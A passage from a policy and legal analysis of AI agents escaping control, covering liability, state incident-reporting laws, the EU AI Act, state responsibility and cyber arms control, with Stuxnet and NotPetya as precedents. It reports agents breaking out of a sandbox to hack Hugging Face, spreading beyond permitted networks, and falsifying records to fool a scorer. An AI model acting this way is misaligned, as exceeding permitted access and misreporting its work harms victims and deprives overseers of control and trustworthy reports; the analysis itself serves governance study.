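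The developer's position would be weaker if the criminal had told the agent to stay inside the manufacturer's network and the agent had spread beyond it anyway. To escape liability for the spread, the developer might have to argue that the model acted on its own, a defence that AB 316 rules out in California. The victims would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Proving either would be harder if the criminal had retrained an open-weight model, because the retraining might have caused the agent to ignore the instruction.

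In Case B, the tester is responsible for the prompt, the network limits and the monitoring, while the developer is responsible for the model and for warning customers about its known faults. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was far less likely to attack outside projects when the researchers had prohibited internet use. If the developer of the tester's model had similar results and didn't disclose them, the tester could blame the developer for failing to warn it. If the developer told every customer to include an explicit ban on internet use and the tester left it out, most of the blame would move to the tester. The manufacturer might also share some of the blame if it had promised to block connections to its suppliers during the test and forgot.

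US courts can often divide damages by each party's share of the fault. If the 60 organisations lost $6 million and a jury found the tester 70% responsible and the developer 30%, the tester would owe $4.2 million and the developer $1.8 million. Courts in some states can make one defendant cover another's share, so a developer with a small part of the blame could have to pay most of the damages if the tester went bankrupt.

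Sometimes neither party is clearly at fault, for example when a model misunderstands an ordinary user's command. Above the Law mentions a proposal by the scholars Mark Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka to give models a form of corporate personhood and an insurance policy, funded by a pool that developers and users both pay into. Victims could recover their costs without proving who was to blame. The same pool could cover the spread in Case B, but the law could also require developers and users to carry insurance without making the model a legal person.

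## Which incidents the law requires companies to report

Reporting laws set deadlines of days or hours, while courts may take years to decide who pays for an escape. But these laws cover only incidents that fit their definitions, some of which use disputed terms such as "loss of control". Whether a company has to report an escape to a government can therefore depend on how the incident is classified.

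California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first such law in the United States. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a "critical safety incident" the same way.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report falls on frontier developers, which are those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they have to report four kinds of incident:

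1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

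A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

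The definition of the second kind of incident covers both crimes and loss of control, so a developer does not have to decide which of the two an escape was. The third kind must be a loss of control, a term SB 53 does not define.

According to California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

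New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set different deadlines and recipients for incident reports.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Same as New York |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
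| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

Developers can file very short reports that give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". The reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public summaries will not name the companies.

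### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so it could only have been reportable as the fourth kind of incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the elements of that category the same month and doubted that the attack met all of them. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, provides more evidence on each element.

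The first element is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, but at the time nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide this. METR later found that some agents had falsified records, mostly to fool the scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. A regulator could answer that OpenAI relied on the scorer to find out what its models had done. The new evidence makes this element easier to meet, especially because the law refers to "a frontier model", so deception by one is enough.

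The deception also has to happen outside a test designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly than the text of SB 53 does, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this requirement, and METR's finding that the prompt told agents to use one specific vulnerability supports their view.

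Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this attack was far from causing mass injury or destruction. METR's report makes the attack look more dangerous, because it shows how much the agents gained by working together. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of catastrophic conduct. But under SB 53 the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and a few faked log entries, which were much less alarming than the hacking, hardly do that.

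On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR's report came out 16 days later. It strengthens the case on deception, but the link to catastrophic risk is still weak, so Snow's answer is still defensible.

A duty to report would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack any sooner. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, well within both the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines. Both deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never searches its records may never have to report anything. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but its staff did not find it until August.

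The fourth kind of incident also excludes deception of anyone other than the developer. In UK AISI's tests, an agent used fake identities against a software maintainer, but this would not count because the maintainer was an outsider.

### Case A and the meaning of "loss of control"

These laws require only the model's developer to report an incident, not the criminal in Case A or the tester in Case B. The developer of an open-weight model might never find out about the incident. The model might also be too small for the law to cover. Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a model that fits on a single GPU and was probably below the computing threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

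If the agent does use a frontier model, the case would count as the second kind of incident only if property damage exceeded $1 billion, an average of about $16 million for each of the 61 victims. Some of their losses, such as the cost of staff time, might not count as property damage.

Suppose one of the 60 is a hospital, and the agent disables equipment there and injures a patient. A single injury is enough for the third kind of incident, but only if it results from a loss of control. The developer could argue that it had nothing to report because a criminal had misused its model. A regulator could reply that by the third day nobody could stop all 400 copies. Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer would probably win, because the organisations cleaned every machine within a month. Under the looser definitions, it would have to report the incident.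 If the criminal had ordered the attack on the hospital and the agent had obeyed, the developer might not have to report the same injury at all.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no billion-dollar minimum, so Case A could qualify much more easily than in California. But an agent that escaped without causing any such harm would not meet the definition.

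The European Commission is also looking at whether OpenAI and Anthropic managed the risks properly. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found those documents insufficient.

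The Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the Act.

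The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both Scannell and an unnamed Commission official, who replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

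The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't show that the Act allows it to. Scannell's reading is closer to the purpose of a testing exemption, but it is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind a few of the attacking agents. If OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU, it could not argue that the model wasn't yet on the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

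Ignoring the Commission's questions is still risky despite the dispute. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

### Reports based on surprise or capability

Arnold and Llerena suggest changing the rules so that companies report incidents that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would still require a report, but an incident could qualify without either. Companies would also have to report the theft of model weights before anyone got hurt.

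The Hugging Face attack would qualify on all of these grounds. Anthropic's break-ins would qualify at least as security failures, whether or not Claude understood that its targets were real. In Case A, a developer that learned of the spread would have to report it whether it blamed the criminal or the model.

Surprise is the least reliable of these triggers because it depends on what a company's staff expect. If OpenAI's staff were already used to agents getting around limits, as Salib suspects, they might not have thought the message board they found in May surprising enough to report. A trigger based on what the agents did, such as gaining administrator rights without permission, would have been harder to overlook.

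A broad trigger could also bring an agency too many trivial reports, since agents often do unexpected things. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators adjust the scope as they learn which incidents matter. California has less room to do this under SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer by January 2027, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

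### Independent investigations

A regulator that learned of an escape would still need to know why it happened, which a short statement from the developer is unlikely to explain. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and thoroughly investigate the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

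According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts.

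METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell far short of this because OpenAI restricted the investigation's scope and METR's access to the research model. A legal right of access would help future investigators most when a company wants to hide something embarrassing.

Illinois will come closer than the other two states. From 2028, large developers there will have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and must have access to unredacted versions of its published safety documents. But the audit checks whether the company follows the law's safety and transparency rules, not why a particular agent escaped.

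### Costs and the incentive to look away

The main objection to broader duties is that they cost money and could discourage testing. The developer that tests its models hardest, with safeguards switched off, will probably find the most bad behaviour and have the most to report, so a competitor that barely tests might look safer. Companies might also be less willing to search their old transcripts the way Anthropic did if everything they found could be used against them.

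Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less. To keep costs down, companies could report most incidents periodically and send only a brief notice during an emergency. Companies could also combine incidents into anonymous reports, which would reduce the penalty for reporting honestly.

These measures address the objection about cost better than the one about incentives. Confidentiality keeps a report from the public but not necessarily from prosecutors. In Illinois, the attorney general will receive every report directly. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack and has since faced investigations and legal action over it. Lawmakers could limit the use of a report against the company that filed it, while still allowing victims to sue using other evidence.

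Leaving disclosure to the companies has drawbacks too. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53. They had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

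## State-launched agents, state responsibility and cyber arms control

The state agency in Case C is unlikely to report the escaped agent. It wanted secret access to the manufacturer's designs, and admitting that copies had reached 60 other organisations would expose the operation. The victims' governments would have to find out who launched the agent and then decide whether they have a claim under international law. No state is known to have lost an AI agent in this way, but Stuxnet and NotPetya, two worms that did not use AI, spread far beyond their apparent targets.

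### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel developed Stuxnet to break the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, according to *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a June 2012 New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Neither government has openly admitted this. The report relied on unnamed officials, but officials separately confirmed its main points to The Washington Post, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*

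The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB drives and across local networks until it reached a computer that programmed the centrifuges' controllers. It then made the centrifuges speed up or slow down until they broke, while the control room saw normal readings. The last of the attacks, in 2010, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. US officials estimated that the campaign delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though some experts doubted that estimate.

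By 29 September 2010, the worm had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*. About 60% were in Iran, and most of the rest were in Indonesia and India. The worm did little harm outside Iran because it attacked only a particular industrial set-up.

The worm's escape has two explanations. Officials told President Obama that a programming error had let the worm onto an engineer's computer, and that the worm did not detect the change when the engineer left Natanz and went online. Symantec's analysis suggests that the worm's design was responsible. Each copy carried a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The worm had apparently spread from them to their business partners. Symantec thought the attackers might have accepted this "collateral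 damage" as necessary to reach a computer with no internet connection. Both explanations could be true, since the worm had several versions.

The developers set some limits on the worm's spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, though that limit was still high enough for an outbreak to grow. The worm also had an expiry date in June 2012.

When Obama learned that the worm had escaped, he asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" He then ordered the attacks to continue, and two newer versions hit Natanz within weeks. Iran at first denied that its plants had been hit, then said it had contained the worm, and later set up a military cyber unit. No other affected country is known to have made a legal claim.

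### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya began spreading from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company whose accounting program many businesses in the country used. It demanded a ransom, but paying could not recover the data because the worm had permanently destroyed it. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Most of the best-known victims were multinational companies.

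WIRED listed the losses that the biggest victims reported, including $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion in total. The White House estimated the losses of all victims at $10 billion, which is the figure usually cited. These figures are rough. A later US indictment put the combined losses of a FedEx subsidiary, a hospital group and a large US drug company at nearly $1 billion, which is less than WIRED's figures for Merck and FedEx alone.

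Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, went about a week without the computer systems it needed for surgery, cardiology and radiology. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* calls this a threat to public health and safety.

Britain blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the United States followed within hours. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and said it was part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had also infected Russian computers (Fortune, 2018). Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm that nobody can control may well spread back to the country that launched it.

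The US and the European Union responded to NotPetya and other cyberattacks with sanctions and criminal charges, none of which compensated the victims. In March 2018, the US Treasury sanctioned Russian individuals and organisations, citing NotPetya among other attacks. In July 2020, the European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, with travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three entities, according to EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*. The attacks included NotPetya. That October, a US grand jury indicted six officers of Russia's military intelligence service and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya.

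### What makes the spread a state's wrongful act

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on when a state is responsible in its 2001 articles. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations.

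Attribution in this sense comes after the technical work of tracing an attack to particular machines and people. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Coco and Rotondo, 2025) separates the types of attribution before turning to the legal rules. Once investigators have traced the agent in Case C to the agency, the legal step is fairly easy. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state, and under Article 7 this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. Neither article was written to cover software that disobeys instructions, but the agency's decision to launch the agent is already an act of the state.

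The state would have a better defence if it had hired a private company to run the agent. Article 8 covers private parties that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the state could argue that it had instructed the company to enter only one network.

A state would find it much harder to argue, as an excuse, that it lost control of the agent. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet an obligation, unless the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or it had accepted the risk. A state that launches a self-copying agent has probably done both.

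Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, which automated systems make harder to find. This is less of a problem in Case C than it sounds, because the commission's commentary does not make intent a general condition of responsibility. Whether intent matters depends on the obligation the state has broken.

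### Whether an unintended victim has a claim

Showing that the state broke an obligation is the difficult part, because Case C began as espionage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by independent experts convened by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the methods used might. Governments and lawyers often consult the manual, but it is not binding.

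The other victims' states would probably argue that the agent violated their sovereignty. The manual's experts agreed that a cyber operation can violate a country's sovereignty by causing physical damage there. They thought disabling equipment could sometimes qualify too, but disagreed on how serious the loss of function had to be. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

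A state with a damaged hospital would therefore have a much stronger claim than a state where the agent had quietly copied itself onto a few office machines, even though the agency had aimed at neither. The claimant would also have to show causation. *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) describes the usual test: the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The 60 organisations would not have been harmed if the agency had not launched the agent. After Stuxnet and NotPetya, it would be hard for any state to call such a spread unforeseeable.

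Winning the legal argument might not lead to compensation. The articles require a responsible state to stop and to make full reparation, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Private victims can sue a foreign state in their own courts, but its immunity usually blocks the claim. An injured state can also take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state comply. However, a government may not think slight damage to three companies is worth a confrontation.

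If the 60 organisations were in 20 countries, every government might reach the same conclusion. A Just Security article on the accumulation of events describes a similar problem with ransomware, where lawyers who assess each attack in isolation can overlook harm spread over many minor victims. The two main cybercrime treaties help little because they cover criminal law and cross-border enforcement and largely leave out state responsibility.

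### The disputed duty of due diligence

Copies of the agent would also run on machines in countries that had no part in launching it, and attack other countries from there. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The court said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this duty to cyber operations with serious adverse consequences abroad and requires the state to take all feasible measures to stop them.

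Several states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, accept such a duty in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established it as a binding rule there, and Israel has expressed similar doubts.

The dispute matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose investigators can show that the attacks came from a country's servers and that its government ignored repeated warnings, but not that its agency launched the agent. If the duty is binding, the government can still be held responsible for doing nothing.

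### Indiscriminate attacks

Stricter rules apply in wartime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says states must not use cyber weapons that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law of armed conflict requires. A state also breaks the law if it could aim a weapon but uses it without doing so.

Stuxnet would do fairly well on this test, because spreading to a computer without damaging it does not count as the kind of harm the rule covers. NotPetya would do badly, since it destroyed data wherever it ran and entered Ukraine through ordinary accounting software. Russia could still raise a technical objection, because the experts disagreed about whether destroying data without damaging the machine amounts to an "attack".

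Case C takes place in peacetime, so these rules would not apply to it. In a war, the agency would need a way to keep its agent off civilian systems, or at least to stop it from harming them. After the Hugging Face attack, the agency could not reasonably rely on a prompt instruction to do this.

### Who paid for NotPetya

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its all-risk property insurance for losses from NotPetya. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack fell under the policies' exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

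In *Merck v. ACE American Insurance*, a New Jersey trial judge sided with Merck in December 2021, and the state's appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court read the exclusion as requiring some involvement of military action, which a cyberattack that reached a drug company through commercial accounting software did not have, whoever was behind it. The court therefore did not need to rule on whether Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear their appeal.

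The White House and the court could both be right about NotPetya. An operation can count as military when assigning blame to a government and still fall outside the wording of an insurance policy's war exclusion that was written before such attacks.

Insurers have since changed their policy wording. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude, at a minimum, losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The damage to the 400 machines in Case C would probably not reach that level, but insurers can write broader exclusions. If a policy excluded every state-backed attack, the 60 organisations could claim for damage by the criminal's agent in Case A and the tester's agent in Case B, but not for identical damage by the agency's agent in Case C.

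### If a foreign company or state had attacked Hugging Face

Schneier writes that "this would be an international crisis" if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had run on a Chinese company's model. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, to imagine a foreign state doing the same things on purpose. He said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and expected the US government to name a threat group and eventually bring an indictment or impose sanctions.

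Schneier changes only the company's nationality, while Chaudhry also makes the attacker a state that acts deliberately. That difference is decisive in law, because a Chinese company's laboratory accident would not be China's wrongful act unless the government had directed or controlled the company. China might still have a duty to stop an attack it knew about.

Politicians might act before the legal analysis is done. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July 2026 and did not learn who was behind them until 20 July. If the evidence that week had pointed to China, many American officials would probably have assumed it was a state operation.

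Past cases support Chaudhry's prediction better than Schneier's. The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 was deliberate and had about 30 targets, yet it led to no obvious crisis. NotPetya did far more damage, but the US took more than eight months to impose its first sanctions, and the EU sanctions and the US indictment came after about three years. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website, which resembles Schneier's case but with an American company instead of a Chinese one. No diplomatic crisis is known to have followed, though Germany and the United States are allies and the harm was much smaller than in Schneier's case.

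Being an American company probably helped OpenAI. It has faced subpoenas and lawsuits over the attack, but Hugging Face's chief executive publicly vouched for OpenAI's intentions, and few Americans would have believed the same account from a Chinese company.

### What states have already agreed

Three existing sets of rules come closest to arms control for hacking agents. None is a binding treaty.

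| Agreement | What it covers | Main gap for Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, controls added in 2013 | Export licences for systems that create, control or deliver intrusion software | Does not limit what a state does with its own tools |
| UN norms of responsible state behaviour, 2015 | Eleven voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure | Says little about unintended spread |
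| Pall Mall Process, launched by Britain and France in 2024 | The market in commercial hacking tools; a voluntary code for states followed in 2025 | Focuses on tools that companies sell, not those an agency builds |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, not including China, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The controls might cover a harness specially designed for breaking into computers. They would be less likely to cover a general-purpose model that is good at breaking into computers, and they exempt software in the public domain, which may well include a model whose weights anyone can download.

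The 2013 wording also made security researchers fear they would need a licence to send details of a flaw to a foreign colleague. In 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

The most useful idea for preventing escapes is precision, one of the Pall Mall code's four principles. Under it, states should develop and use hacking tools in ways that avoid or reduce unintended consequences. A government following this principle would test how far an agent spreads before using it. Under a related UN norm, states should respond to requests for help when malicious activity from their territory hits another country's critical infrastructure. This could help when copies of an agent are on machines in dozens of countries.

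### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that military ethicists have focused on physical autonomous weapons and neglected cyberspace. It recommends political measures, defensive AI, and analogue back-ups that would keep essential services running without computers.

In April 2026, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon called for new international norms on autonomous cyber agents in a *Foreign Affairs* article, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*. The article proposes that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure, agree on rules for reporting major incidents, and set up shared crisis-management tools, according to an automated summary, Lara Translate's *Cyberwar's New Frontier*. The crisis tools would be the most useful of these proposals in Case C, because a government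 that had lost an agent could privately tell another how to recognise and stop it.

UN talks have moved more slowly. In November 2026, negotiators on autonomous weapons agreed to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the result, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks mainly concern weapons that kill people, so any rules might not cover a hacking agent. *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines what discussions of military AI can learn from existing work on cyber norms.

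### Whether cyber arms control could work

States have good reasons to want limits on offensive cyber tools. Their agencies build some of the strongest ones, and others can steal them. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and hackers had leaked a few months earlier. Self-spreading tools can also hurt the state that launches them, or its allies. Obama repeatedly worried that admitting to Stuxnet would let other countries justify their own attacks, and The Irish Times notes that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's.

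The usual objection is that nobody could check whether states were complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agency can copy an agent in minutes and keep it on an ordinary server. NIPP, a US defence think tank, argues against treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. The tester in Case B could also use the same agent, so a ban on possessing it would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

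A rule about use would be easier to check than a ban on possession. Symantec's analysts found Stuxnet's infection limit and its record of past infections by studying captured copies. If states agreed that any self-spreading tool must have an expiry date and a limit on copying, investigators could look for both after an attack. They might also recover an agent's prompt from a captured machine, but a limit written there would show only what the operator asked for, so the limits would have to be in the harness, where the model could not change them.

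Such a rule would come too late for the first victims, and a state could deny that the captured tool was its own. The most capable states may also not want the rule. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign a joint declaration on military AI. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US promises to use AI agents both to defend networks and to disrupt them, according to a Just Security article on AI agents and cyber competition. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that UN efforts will have limited impact as long as the leading powers resist real constraints.

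An agreement on self-spreading tools could prevent an accident like Case C, in which the operator is a government with something to lose. Criminals would not sign it, which is a serious objection to relying on arms control alone, especially now that anyone can download a model that is good at hacking. But the same objection applies equally to treaties on other weapons that criminals want.

To protect against all three operators, governments need measures that work without the attacker's cooperation. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) recommend that the European Union develop a strategy for monitoring autonomous attacks in real time, invest in AI defences, and depend less on American frontier models. Reducing that dependence would matter if an escape led to a dispute with Washington, since European defenders might otherwise need an American company's permission to analyse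 the attack.
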